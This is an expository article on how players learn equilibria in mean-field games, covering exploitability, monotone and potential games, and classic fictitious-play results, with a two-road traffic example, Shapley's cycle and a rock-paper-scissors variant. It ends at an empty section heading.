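# How players learn the population's strategies in mean-field games, and when the learning converges

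## Mean-field games and what a representative player has to estimate

Mean-field game theory studies strategic choice in very large populations, where each player is too small to affect the population but has a payoff that depends on what the population does. Examples include commuters choosing a road, traders in a busy market, and people deciding how much to socialize during an epidemic. The name comes from statistical physics, which replaces the many interactions among particles with a single average one. In the game, the mean field is a distribution that gives the share of the population in each possible state, such as a position, a bank balance or a health condition.

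Two groups developed the theory independently in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, described very many rational players with limited information, each responding to macroscopic facts that result from everyone's actions. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, started from control engineering and built the theory on a consistency requirement that each player's control be optimal against a "mass effect" and that the controls together produce that same effect. Economists had worked with a continuum of players since the 1960s. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that the newer theory can replace the continuum with one typical player, called the representative player, and one distribution.

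When one of N players moves from one state to another, the shares of players in those two states change by 1/N each. If costs vary smoothly with the shares, the effect of this change on any player's cost is of order 1/N. Independent random shocks to the players make the shares fluctuate by order 1/√N. Both effects vanish as N grows, so in the limit a single player cannot influence the population's path, and that path is deterministic unless some shock hits everybody at once. The game then becomes a control problem for one player. Laurière and colleagues list two assumptions behind this step, that all players have the same costs and options and that each responds only to the distribution of the others, not to which player is in which state.

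To solve the control problem, the player must know the path of the population, but that path is made up of other players' solutions to the same problem. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (Fischer, 2014) describes a two-step solution, which involves finding the optimal behaviour for every possible path and then choosing a path that its own optimal behaviour reproduces.

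A game with two routes shows most of the difficulties. Every morning each driver in a large city chooses route A or route B. If a share m of them chooses A, the trip on A takes m hours, while the trip on B always takes 0.65 hours. When m is below 0.65, drivers on B would save time by switching to A, and when m is above 0.65, drivers on A would save time by switching to B. The only share at which no driver has a reason to switch is 0.65, and both routes then take 39 minutes.

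### The model in costs

In the general game, time runs in steps n = 0, 1, …, T. At each step, a player is in one of finitely many states x and chooses one of finitely many actions a. The player incurs a cost c(x, a, μₙ), where μₙ is the mean field at time n, and moves to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a, μₙ). Because p can depend on μₙ, the model covers cases such as infection, where the risk rises with the share of the population already ill. The starting distribution μ₀ is known.

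A strategy π assigns to each time and state a probability πₙ(a | x) for every action. If the whole population uses π, it moves by the rule

μₙ₊₁(x′) = Σ μₙ(x) πₙ(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μₙ), summed over all x and a.

Applying the rule T times, starting from μ₀, gives the sequence of mean fields, called the flow. M(π) denotes the flow that π produces.

Now let one player use π while the population follows some flow μ, which may or may not be M(π). The player's expected total cost is

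J(π, μ) = E[ Σₙ c(xₙ, aₙ, μₙ) ],

where the player's own state evolves under its own strategy and the population's flow. A best response to μ is a strategy that makes J(π, μ) as small as possible; BR(μ) is the set of them. Because μ stays fixed during this calculation, the player can find a best response by ordinary dynamic programming, working backwards from T. Its strategy need not look at the crowd along the way either, since a player who knows the flow already knows where the crowd will be at time n. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, write the same model with rewards to maximise, and Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, with costs to minimise. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and nothing else changes.

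A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy π that satisfies

π ∈ BR(M(π)).

A policy π is an equilibrium if it is a best response to the flow that results when everyone uses it. Equivalently, a flow is an equilibrium if some best response to it produces the same flow when everyone adopts it. Doncel and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists whenever costs and transitions depend continuously on the distribution and players may randomise. Randomisation is needed even in the two-road example, where no equilibrium has every driver choosing the same road with certainty.

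No real population is infinite, so the equilibrium is useful only as an approximation. If each of N players uses the equilibrium strategy, the result is rarely an exact Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but the most that anyone can save by deviating tends to zero as N grows. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first general rate for continuous-time games, of order 1/√N, and *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) gives a bound of the same order for finitely many states. The error is smaller in the two-road example. If N drivers each take A with probability 0.65, a driver on A adds to the traffic there and expects a cost of 0.65 + 0.35/N, so switching to B for good saves 0.2275/N, which is less than a second with a thousand drivers. Most such guarantees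 hold on average over players' starting conditions, but Djete and Touzi prove versions that hold uniformly. The reverse approximation can fail, because games with N players can have equilibria that the mean-field game lacks. Doncel and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always saves one unit. With N patient players, "cooperate until somebody defects" is an equilibrium and costs each of them 1 per unit of time. In the limit, a single defector does not change the distribution, so nobody can punish it, and the only equilibrium is universal defection, which costs each player 2 per unit of time.

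### States, actions or strategies

The player's belief is its current estimate of the population. A belief can be about any of three objects, which differ in how much information about the population they contain.

The distribution of states is the least detailed description of the population that a player may need to estimate. It is all that J requires in the model above, since costs and transitions depend on the population only through μₙ. In other games, the player needs the joint distribution of states and actions. For example, a trader's cost may depend on how much everyone else is currently buying, which can't be determined from the distribution of holdings. Laurière and colleagues stress that the joint distribution in general contains more information than the separate distributions of states and actions, because actions depend on states. Suppose half the drivers live in the north,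 half live in the south, and half of all drivers take A. The separate distributions are the same whether the drivers on A are all the northerners or half of each district, but the joint distributions differ.

Dividing the joint distribution by the distribution of states gives the share of players in state x who choose a. This is the population's average behaviour in x, and it is defined for every x that players visit. The average does not show which players do what. That information is in the strategy distribution, the most detailed object, which gives the share of the population that follows each strategy.

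Suppose two cities each have the two roads, A and B. In the first, every driver chooses at random each morning, taking A with probability 0.65. In the second, 65% of drivers always take A and 35% always take B. A traffic counter on either road gives the same reading in both cities every day. Only someone who recorded number plates on two successive mornings could tell the cities apart, because 45.5% of drivers in the first change roads from one day to the next and none in the second do.

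This holds well beyond two roads. Suppose group i makes up a share wᵢ of the population, uses strategy πⁱ and has state distribution μⁱₙ at time n. Let everyone instead use the single randomised strategy

π̄ₙ(a | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μⁱₙ(x) πⁱₙ(a | x) / Σᵢ wᵢ μⁱₙ(x).

The numerator is the share of the whole population that is in x and does a, and the denominator is the share in x. If the randomising population has the same state distribution as the divided one at time n, the formula gives it the same joint distribution of states and actions, and therefore the same state distribution at n + 1. Both start from μ₀, so their state distributions agree at every time. Perrin and colleagues use this formula with past rounds of learning in place of groups. The weights μⁱₙ(x) are essential because the groups may be in different states. If one group has gone left and the other right, the players now on the left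 all belong to the first group, but a plain average would have half of them follow the second group's strategy.

An observer who sees only the flow, or even the joint distribution, cannot recover the strategy distribution. A player does not need it to choose a best response, because J depends on the population only through the flow. Equilibrium does not require everyone to behave alike either, and *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves the N-player approximation for a collection of individual policies. The strategy distribution matters when the player wants to predict how the population will behave in new circumstances. For example, drivers who take A out of habit and drivers who take A because it was clear yesterday produce the same traffic on ordinary days, but their choices can differ once a burst water main disrupts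 A.

### Exploitability, monotone games and potential games

How far is a strategy from equilibrium? Exploitability answers in units of cost:

φ(π) = J(π, M(π)) − min over ρ of J(ρ, M(π)).

When everyone uses π, φ(π) is the amount a single player can save by switching to the best alternative ρ. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. Perrin and colleagues warn that φ scales with the costs, so a value is meaningful only when compared with another from the same game. In the two-road example, if each driver takes A with probability m, then φ = m(m − 0.65) for m above 0.65 and φ = (1 − m)(0.65 − m) below it. The saving is 0.35 when everyone takes A and 0.65 when everyone takes B.

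Whether a learning process converges depends a good deal on the structure of the costs, and the theory relies mostly on two kinds of structure. Both are easiest to state when the population does not affect transitions and the cost is the sum of a private part and a part that depends on the population, c(x, a, μ) = c₀(x, a) + f(x, μ).

Such a game is monotone, in the sense of Lasry and Lions, if for any two distributions μ and μ′

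Σₓ [f(x, μ) − f(x, μ′)] [μ(x) − μ′(x)] ≥ 0.

Roughly, a state's cost rises when it gains players. If the inequality is strict whenever μ and μ′ differ, there is only one equilibrium flow. To see why, suppose π with flow μ and π′ with flow μ′ are both equilibria. Then J(π, μ) ≤ J(π′, μ) and J(π′, μ′) ≤ J(π, μ′). When we add the two inequalities, the private costs cancel, leaving the sum above, totalled over all times n, at most zero. Under strict monotonicity, this is possible only if the flows are the same. Different strategies may still produce the same flow. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) proposes two other conditions that are sufficient for a unique equilibrium.

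In a potential game, the crowd-dependent cost is the derivative of a single function F of the distribution:

f(x, μ) = ∂F(μ)/∂μ(x).

If a small group of players moves from state y to state x, F changes in proportion to f(x, μ) − f(y, μ), the change in crowd cost that each mover experiences. Private costs aside, moves that benefit the individual therefore lower F. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether f has a potential: it does if and only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric for shifts that keep the total population at one. An extra player in y must affect the cost of being in x as much as an extra player in x affects the cost of being in y.

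Neither monotonicity nor having a potential implies the other. In a mean-field version of rock-paper-scissors, more players on rock make scissors worse, while more players on scissors make rock better. These effects have opposite signs, so the game has no potential, but its monotonicity sum is exactly zero, which satisfies the weak inequality. A game from Magnino and colleagues, in which visitors to a beach enjoy a crowd, has symmetric derivatives and therefore a potential, but it is not monotone because states become more attractive as they fill up.

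The two-road game has both properties. Treat the chosen road as the state. The cost of B never changes, so only A contributes to the monotonicity sum, and the sum is (m − m′)², which is positive whenever m and m′ differ. The potential is

F(m) = m²/2 + 0.65(1 − m).

The derivative of F, m − 0.65, is the travel time on A minus the travel time on B. F falls until m = 0.65 and rises afterwards, so its lowest point is the equilibrium. The total time spent on the road is a different function, m² + 0.65(1 − m), which is smallest at m = 0.325, where the average trip takes about 33 minutes instead of 39. Selfish drivers minimise the potential F, which leaves out the delay they cause to others.

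### Responding to yesterday's traffic

Suppose the drivers do not know the equilibrium and have to find it by playing the game repeatedly, one round a day. If the game has many time steps, a round is the whole game from 0 to T, and players learn between rounds. The obvious rule is to take the road that would have been faster in yesterday's traffic. Each round then replaces the flow μ by M(π) for some π in BR(μ). An equilibrium is defined as a flow that satisfies μ = M(π) for some such π, so if the flow stops changing from one round to the next, it is an equilibrium.

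It does not come to rest. Say the traffic was evenly split on the day before the first round.

| Day | Belief (yesterday's m) | Share on A today | Average share on A so far | Exploitability of today's play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

All the drivers choose A, find it full, move to B, learn that A was empty, and move back, and this repeats forever. Every other starting point leads to the same cycle, except exactly 0.65, where drivers are indifferent and any choice is possible. The cycle occurs even though the game has a unique equilibrium, is strictly monotone and has a convex potential.

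The oscillations arise because the best response jumps. Beliefs of 0.64 and 0.66 are close together but produce the most different traffic patterns possible. Repeatedly applying a map is guaranteed to converge if the map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed number below one. Magnino and colleagues show that this condition essentially never holds in an interesting game with finitely many states and actions. In their own example of a contraction, the penalty for moving is so large that nobody ever moves. Laurière and colleagues report the same oscillations in richer games. The usual remedy is to slow the process down, which fictitious play does by having players respond to the average of all past rounds instead of the latest one.

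### Four senses of convergence

Results about learning say that something converges, and the something varies.

Convergence may mean that players' beliefs settle. For example, a driver's estimate of m might reach 0.65 and stop changing with more data. Stable beliefs alone don't show that the driver has learned m, since a driver who believes m is 0.5 regardless of the data also has stable beliefs.

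Convergence of play is a stronger condition, because it requires the strategy in use to approach an equilibrium strategy. In the two-road example, this can fail even when beliefs converge to the truth. Drivers who share any belief other than exactly 0.65 and respond to it exactly all take the same road, so the share on A is 0 or 1 each day, however close their belief is to the truth. Play can converge only if drivers randomise, or differ in what they believe or how they respond.

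Convergence of average play is a weaker requirement, because it concerns only the mean over all rounds so far. In the table, average play does converge, but to 0.5, which is not an equilibrium. Suppose the whole city took A on 13 days out of every 20 and B on the other 7. Average play would then match the equilibrium exactly, but drivers would spend an hour on the road on A days and 39 minutes on B days, an average of nearly 53 minutes, against 39 in equilibrium. When play converges on average, the strategy for an analyst to recommend from then on is the visit-weighted mixture π̄ of the past strategies. Laurière and colleagues note that the last strategy in the sequence does not in general produce the average flow.

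Finally, exploitability may go to zero, but it can do so for the average strategy without doing so for each day's play. In the 13-in-20 city, the average strategy has exploitability zero, while the exploitability of a single day's play never falls below 0.35. Exploitability can also be small when the flow is far from equilibrium, because it measures only how much time a driver could save by switching. If A took 0.65 + 0.001(m − 0.65) hours, the equilibrium would still be m = 0.65. With every driver on A, the exploitability would be only 0.00035 hours, little more than a second, but the flow would be as far from equilibrium as before.

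## Fictitious play before mean-field games, 1951 to 2006

George Brown devised fictitious play as a way to compute the value of a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces the rule to an unpublished 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, which Brown followed with a short paper in 1951. Two people play the same game over and over. After an arbitrary first move, each player does the following in every round:

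1. Count how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.
2. Divide by the number of rounds to get frequencies.
3. Treat these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the opponent will choose the next action.
4. Play a best response to that mixed strategy.
5. Observe the opponent's action and add it to the counts.

The player does not need to store the whole history. Let ȳₙ be the vector of frequencies after n rounds, and let yₙ be the action in round n, written as a distribution with all its weight on that action. Then

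ȳₙ = ȳₙ₋₁ + (yₙ − ȳₙ₋₁)/n.

In round n of fictitious play, a player moves their belief 1/n of the way towards the latest observation. In round 100, an observation therefore changes a frequency in that belief by at most one percentage point. Drivers who respond to yesterday's traffic move their belief the whole way every day.

Weighting all observations equally makes sense if the process that generates them doesn't change. For example, someone who draws coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, can estimate the share of red balls by the share of red draws. Brown's player treats the opponent's moves the same way, as independent draws from one fixed set of probabilities.

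### The rule on two roads

In the two-road game, each driver plays against all the others and averages the share m of drivers on road A over time. All drivers see the same traffic, so they hold the same belief and make the same choice.

Suppose everyone takes B in the first round. The average share on A is then 0, so everyone takes A in the second round, which raises the average to 1/2. That is still below 0.65, so everyone takes A again. The average is now 2/3, and everyone goes back to B. Over the first eight rounds the average is

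0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 4/7, 5/8,

and it keeps closing in on 0.65. To see why, let Sₙ be the number of rounds on A so far minus 0.65n. A round on A raises S by 0.35, and a round on B lowers it by 0.65. Drivers take A only when S is zero or negative and B only when it is zero or positive, so S never leaves the interval from −0.65 to 0.35. The average share is Sₙ/n away from the equilibrium, which is at most 0.0065 after a hundred rounds.

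Play itself never settles, and all the drivers still choose a single road each day. After twenty rounds they have taken A 13 times, the same proportion as in the 13-in-20 city described earlier.

### Zero-sum games and potential games

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's rule works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Robinson tracks the total that each action of the first player would have earned against the opponent's actual play, and the total that each action of the second player would have cost. When divided by the number of rounds, the highest of the first totals is an upper bound on the value of the game, and the lowest of the second is a lower bound. The gap between these bounds is the exploitability of the players' average strategies, which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from their own average. Robinson showed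 that this gap tends to zero.

The proof is by induction on the size of the game. It divides the history of play into blocks of T rounds. In some blocks, every action of both players is a best response at some moment. No total can change by more than a per round, where a is the largest payoff in absolute value, so the totals cannot be far apart when such a block ends. Because the game is zero-sum, the gap between the highest and lowest totals, before dividing by the number of rounds, is then at most 4aT, however long play has lasted. In any other block, at least one action is never a best response, so the players are playing a smaller game without it. By the induction hypothesis, fictitious play converges in the smaller game, so for large enough T the gap grows by less than εT/2 over the block. After n rounds the gap is therefore below 4aT + εn/2, which is less than εn once n exceeds 8aT/ε.

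This argument gives little idea of how fast the error falls, because T depends on block lengths in smaller games, which depend on block lengths in still smaller games. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after n rounds falls like 1/√n. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game in which both players choose a number from 1 to k and the first player wins one unit if the numbers match. If ties between equally good choices break unfavourably, the error can fall as slowly as n^(−1/k). At that rate, with ten numbers, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds.

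Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved convergence for potential games in 1996. The two-road game shows how a potential helps. One round of fictitious play changes the game's potential F, taken at the average share, by

F(m̄ₙ) − F(m̄ₙ₋₁) = −φ(m̄ₙ₋₁)/n + (mₙ − m̄ₙ₋₁)²/(2n²).

Here mₙ is the share on A in round n, either 0 or 1, and φ(m̄) is the exploitability when every driver takes A with probability m̄. The first term is the fall in F from moving towards a best response, and the second is a correction for overshooting. The corrections have a finite total because the sum of 1/n² is finite. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so if φ stayed above some positive level, F would fall without limit, which is impossible. φ also cannot keep returning to that level, because the average moves so slowly that each return would last for a number of rounds proportional to n, and infinitely many returns would again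 push F down without limit. Therefore φ tends to zero.

The same reasoning works for two players with a common payoff, with one gain term for each player. It extends to other potential games because the players have the same best responses as they would if everyone's payoff were the potential.

Berger has an even shorter proof for Brown's original version, in which the players take turns to update. Suppose a player switches from action i to action k. Action i was a best response to the opponent's old average and k is a best response to the new one. The two averages differ only by the opponent's latest action, so k must do at least as well as i against that action. If no two actions ever tie against an opponent's action, every switch raises the potential. There are only finitely many pairs of actions, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

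Berger's proof fails when players update at the same time, as they do in nearly all later work. Two people who want to meet but start in different places may both switch and miss each other again. Drivers in a city also update at the same time, so the proof does not cover them.

### Shapley's cycle

After Robinson's theorem, Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that beliefs also converge in games with two actions per player. Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed that they can fail to converge when each player has three actions. In his example, both players choose a number from 1 to 3. The first player wins one unit if the numbers match. The second wins one unit if their number is one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each number with probability 1/3.

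Both players start on 1. The second player eventually moves to 3, the first follows to 3, the second moves to 2, the first follows to 2, and so on through six pairs of choices and back to the start. A player switches only after the opponent's average has moved far enough, which takes more rounds as the history grows. In the long run, each stretch of identical play is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The averages keep swinging by the same amount and never approach the equilibrium. In the two-road game, no stretch lasts more than two rounds, so the swings shrink toward zero.

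Shapley showed that the failure to converge does not depend on the exact payoffs or on how players break ties, but the number of actions matters. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proved that the continuous-time version converges in two-player games where one player has only two actions, apart from degenerate games with ties. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes that the cycle also arises under many learning rules other than Brown's, including multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm.

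### From beliefs to a population

If the rounds follow one another so quickly that time t is continuous, the average x obeys

dx/dt = (b − x)/t, where b is a best response to x.

The average slows down as t grows. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) remove the slowdown by measuring time as s = log t, which gives

dx/ds = b − x.

This is the best-response dynamic. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017), in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, derive it from a single large population without mentioning beliefs. In a short time ε, a random fraction ε of the players switch to a best response b to the population's current distribution of strategies x, while the rest keep their strategies. The distribution becomes (1 − ε)x + εb, and letting ε shrink to zero gives the same equation.

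In fictitious play, x is the average of past play, and the whole population can switch at once. In the population model, x describes what people are doing today, and only a few of them switch at a time. If all drivers start on B, the best-response dynamic raises the share on A to 0.65 after about 1.05 units of time and keeps it there. If one driver in ten reconsiders each day, the share ends up moving between 0.585 and 0.685. It does not converge exactly, but daily traffic stays close to equilibrium, which never happens under fictitious play.

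The change of clock also affects convergence rates. *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017) proves that the continuous-time process converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game, from almost every starting point. Since s is the logarithm of the number of rounds n, an error that shrinks exponentially in s shrinks only like a power of 1/n. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that the original rule can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, even with two players who have identical payoffs. The two results are compatible, because a fast eventual rate in one fixed game does not limit how quickly the number of rounds needed grows as games get larger.

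### Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses

Now let one large population play rock-paper-scissors in random pairs. A win earns 1, a loss costs 2 and a tie pays nothing. If shares r, p and s of the population play rock, paper and scissors, the expected payoffs are

rock: s − 2p, paper: r − 2s, scissors: p − 2r.

In the only equilibrium, each action gets one third of the play, and each player's expected payoff is −1/3. If the payoff from a loss were −1 instead of −2, the game would be zero-sum. Robinson's theorem would then apply, because two players who start the same way and break ties the same way always choose the same action, so their play matches that of a single population. With a payoff of −2 for a loss, the game has no potential, and its monotonicity sum is negative for any two different distributions.

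Suppose everyone starts with rock and, in a tie, keeps the current action.

| Everyone plays | Rounds in a row | Average afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Paper | 4 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 |
| Scissors | 11 | 0.06, 0.25, 0.69 |
| Rock | 25 | 0.63, 0.10, 0.27 |
| Paper | 53 | 0.28, 0.61, 0.12 |
| Scissors | 109 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.59 |
| Rock | 221 | 0.58, 0.13, 0.28 |

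The average strategy settles into a triangular path around the equilibrium, with corners at (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). Between one corner and the next, everyone plays the same action, and the shares of the other two halve. Halving those shares takes as many rounds as have already been played, so each streak lasts about twice as long as the previous one. Along the triangle, the exploitability of the average strategy never falls below 2/7.

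This path is the Shapley triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the best-response dynamic approaches such polygons in rock-paper-scissors, in Shapley's game and in a three-player version of matching pennies. They also found that the time average of the replicator dynamic, in which strategies spread in proportion to their advantage, leads to the same polygons. Bednarik and Hofbauer give the largest strategy share at each corner as b²/(a² + ab + b²), where a is the gain from a win and b the loss from a defeat. As b falls towards a, the triangle shrinks to the equilibrium, and when b is below a, the best-response dynamic converges to the equilibrium.

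Failing to reach equilibrium doesn't hurt the players here. When they all choose the same action, they tie and get 0, which is better than the −1/3 they would get in equilibrium. In *Learning in unprofitable games*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025) studied other three-action games in which players get no more in equilibrium than they can guarantee themselves. They found that learning may approach a mixed equilibrium, move away from it or circle it.

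*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2014) also found cycles among human players in the laboratory. When players could adjust continuously, the size, speed and direction of the cycles fit standard learning models. When players moved simultaneously in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent. Bednarik and Hofbauer point out that smaller oscillations also persisted in versions of the game where continuous-time theory predicts convergence.

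### Believing in a stationary population

A standing objection to fictitious play is that each player treats the others' behaviour as fixed while they are all revising it by the same rule. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) ask how and when players could come to hold correct beliefs about one another, and a rule based on a false assumption seems at first unlikely to produce such beliefs. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine reply in *The Theory of Learning in Games* (1998) that the assumption becomes approximately right if the process converges. Once the average of past play has settled, treating it as fixed causes only a small error, which keeps shrinking.

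The reply does not help in the rock-paper-scissors game, where players ignore streaks that get longer as play continues. By round 203, they have seen 109 rounds of scissors in a row, yet they still expect rock or paper about 41% of the time.

Even when the average settles, only the overall frequencies are guaranteed to be right. Drivers in the two-road game correctly learn that people take road A 65% of the time, but they miss that everyone takes the same road on any given day and that they never take B two days in a row. A driver who learned nothing and always took B would spend 39 minutes on the road, while drivers who follow Brown's rule average nearly 53.

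Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997), in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, call a process belief affirming if the difference between the payoff a player expects in the next round and the average of the player's past payoffs shrinks to zero over time. They show that neither this property nor convergence of beliefs implies the other. The two-road drivers' beliefs converge, but their trips keep taking longer than they expect. The rock-paper-scissors players expect a payoff close to 0 and get exactly 0, although their beliefs never converge. Monderer and colleagues, and independently Fudenberg and Levine, proved that fictitious play is belief affirming if the share of rounds in which players switch actions falls to zero. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, because every streak is longer than the last, but not with the drivers, who never stay on one road for more than two days.

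## The first convergence proof for mean-field games, and the role of a potential, from 2015

The convergence theorems for fictitious play described so far apply to players who choose from a finite list of actions. In a mean-field game, a strategy is a plan for every time and position, so players often have infinitely many to choose from. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*, were the first to prove that fictitious play converges in such a game. They thought it unrealistic that players could compute the equilibrium of so complicated a game, so they asked whether players would learn it by playing repeatedly, like commuters who revise their traffic forecast every day.

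Their game runs in continuous time from 0 to T. Each player has a position x and chooses a velocity at every moment, while independent random noise also pushes the player around. The player pays for moving, pays a running cost f(x, m(t)) that depends on the mean field m(t), and pays a final cost g(x, m(T)). A round has four steps:

1. All players hold the same guess m̄ⁿ of the flow.
2. Each player works out the cheapest way to move if the guess is right.
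3. Everyone moves that way. This produces a new flow mⁿ⁺¹, which everyone observes.
4. The new guess is the average of all the flows observed so far.

The players need some initial guess for the first round, but it does not enter the averages afterwards.

### One equation backwards, one forwards

Step 2 is dynamic programming. Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost, from time t to the end, for a player at x. At time T this is just the final cost g, and the player works backwards from there. Suppose that moving at velocity v costs |v|²/2 per unit of time. Over a short time dt, the player pays (|v|²/2 + f) dt, and the expected remaining cost changes by (∂u/∂t + v·∇u + Δu) dt. Here ∇u is the slope of u in space, and Δu, the sum of its second derivatives, accounts for the noise. The best velocity is −∇u, which points straight downhill in remaining cost. Substituting it gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman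 equation:

−∂u/∂t = Δu − |∇u|²/2 + f(x, m̄ⁿ(t)), with u(T, x) = g(x, m̄ⁿ(T)).

Step 3 moves the population forwards from its known starting distribution m₀. The density of players at a point changes because noise spreads them out and because they travel at velocity −∇u. The Fokker-Planck equation adds up the two effects:

∂m/∂t = Δm + div(m∇u), with m(0) = m₀.

The divergence term, div, is the rate at which players arrive at a point minus the rate at which they leave. This equation is the continuous version of the rule that gives μₙ₊₁ from μₙ.

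In equilibrium, both equations must hold with the same m. In fictitious play, the players can solve them one after the other, because the guess is already fixed when they solve for u. Each round therefore takes one backward pass and one forward pass.

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo point out that Olivier Guéant had earlier used the same algorithm, except that players respond to the latest flow instead of the average. His version converges for a particular class of games with quadratic movement costs, but the proof relies on the iterates moving steadily in one direction, which does not happen in general.

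### Why the gap closes

The proof needs f and g to be derivatives of two functions F and G of the distribution. The game as a whole then has a potential too. Let w = mv be the flux, the density of players times their velocity. With quadratic movement costs, the potential is

Φ(m, w) = ∫∫ |w|²/(2m) dx dt + ∫ F(m(t)) dt + G(m(T)).

The first term is the population's total movement cost.

Using the flux instead of the velocity makes averaging simple, because the Fokker-Planck equation is linear in m and w together. The average of the past fluxes therefore produces exactly the average of the past flows. Dividing the average flux by the average density gives the velocity v̄ of the average strategy. At each position, v̄ weights each past round by how many players it brought there, as in the visit-weighted mixture π̄.

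In each round, the average moves 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the newest flow. To first order, the crowd part of Φ changes by that fraction of the difference in crowd cost between the newest flow and the average. The movement part is convex, so it rises by at most the same fraction of the difference in movement cost. Together, the two differences equal the cost of the best response minus the cost of the average strategy, both against the current guess. This is never positive. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo obtain

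Φₙ₊₁ − Φₙ ≤ −aₙ/(Cn) + C/n²,

where C is a constant that depends only on the game, and

aₙ = ∫∫ m̄ |v̄ − v|² dx dt

is the squared difference between the average velocity v̄ and the best-response velocity v, weighted by the number of players at each point. With quadratic movement costs, half of aₙ is the exploitability of the average strategy, up to an error of order 1/n.

The rest of the proof follows Monderer and Shapley, as in the two-road game. Since Φ has a lower bound and the errors C/n² have a finite sum, the sum of aₙ/n is finite. The guess moves by only about 1/n in round n, and here the best response moves by a similar amount, so aₙ changes too slowly to keep returning to any positive level without making the sum of aₙ/n infinite. Therefore aₙ tends to zero.

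The last step is to show that the limits are equilibria. The flows and value functions stay in a compact set, so every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges. In the limit, the average strategy and the best response have the same velocity and start from the same distribution, so they produce the same flow. Players who expect this flow therefore produce it when they respond optimally, which makes it an equilibrium.

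Unlike in the two-road game, play converges here along with beliefs. The curvature of the movement cost gives every player a single best velocity, which changes only slightly when the guess changes slightly. Drivers choosing between two roads have no such cost, so their best response jumps from one road to the other.

The theorem also assumes that the state space is a torus, so a player who leaves on one side comes back on the other. This removes boundaries from the calculations, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo do not expect it to matter much. The starting distribution must have a smooth, positive density. The costs f and g must vary smoothly with position for every possible crowd and change in a controlled way when the crowd does. This excludes costs that depend on the density at exactly the player's own position, but costs can still depend on the density nearby.

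### When there are several equilibria

Without monotonicity, the theorem guarantees only that every limit point is an equilibrium. Successive flows differ by at most a constant times 1/n, so the limit points form a connected set. If the equilibria are isolated, the process converges to one of them, but the theorem does not determine which one. If f and g are also monotone, then F and G are convex, the game has a single equilibrium, and the whole sequence converges to it from any initial guess.

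A coordination game shows what happens otherwise. People choose between two messaging services, A and B, and want to be where the others are. If a share m uses A, then A costs each of its users 1 − m and B costs each of its users m. There are three equilibria: everyone on B (m = 0), an even split (m = 1/2), and everyone on A (m = 1). The potential is

F(m) = m − m²,

because its derivative, 1 − 2m, is the cost of A minus the cost of B. The monotonicity sum is −2(m − m′)², which is negative whenever m and m′ differ.

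If the initial guess is 0.49, B looks slightly better and everyone chooses it. The average becomes 0, and everyone chooses B from then on. If the initial guess is 0.51, everyone ends up on A. The potential is highest at the even split, and learning stays there only if the people who are indifferent divide exactly in half. If 50.1% of them pick A in the first round, everyone will pick A in the second.

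A potential also doesn't guarantee that people reach the better outcome. If B costs m + 0.2 instead, each person's cost is 0 when everyone uses A and 0.2 when everyone uses B. But any initial guess below 0.4 still leads everyone to B. The potential is now 0.8m − m², which is 0 when everyone uses B and −0.2 when everyone uses A. Fictitious play lowers the potential from its starting point, so it can end at the higher of the two local minima.

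### Paths, and finitely many players

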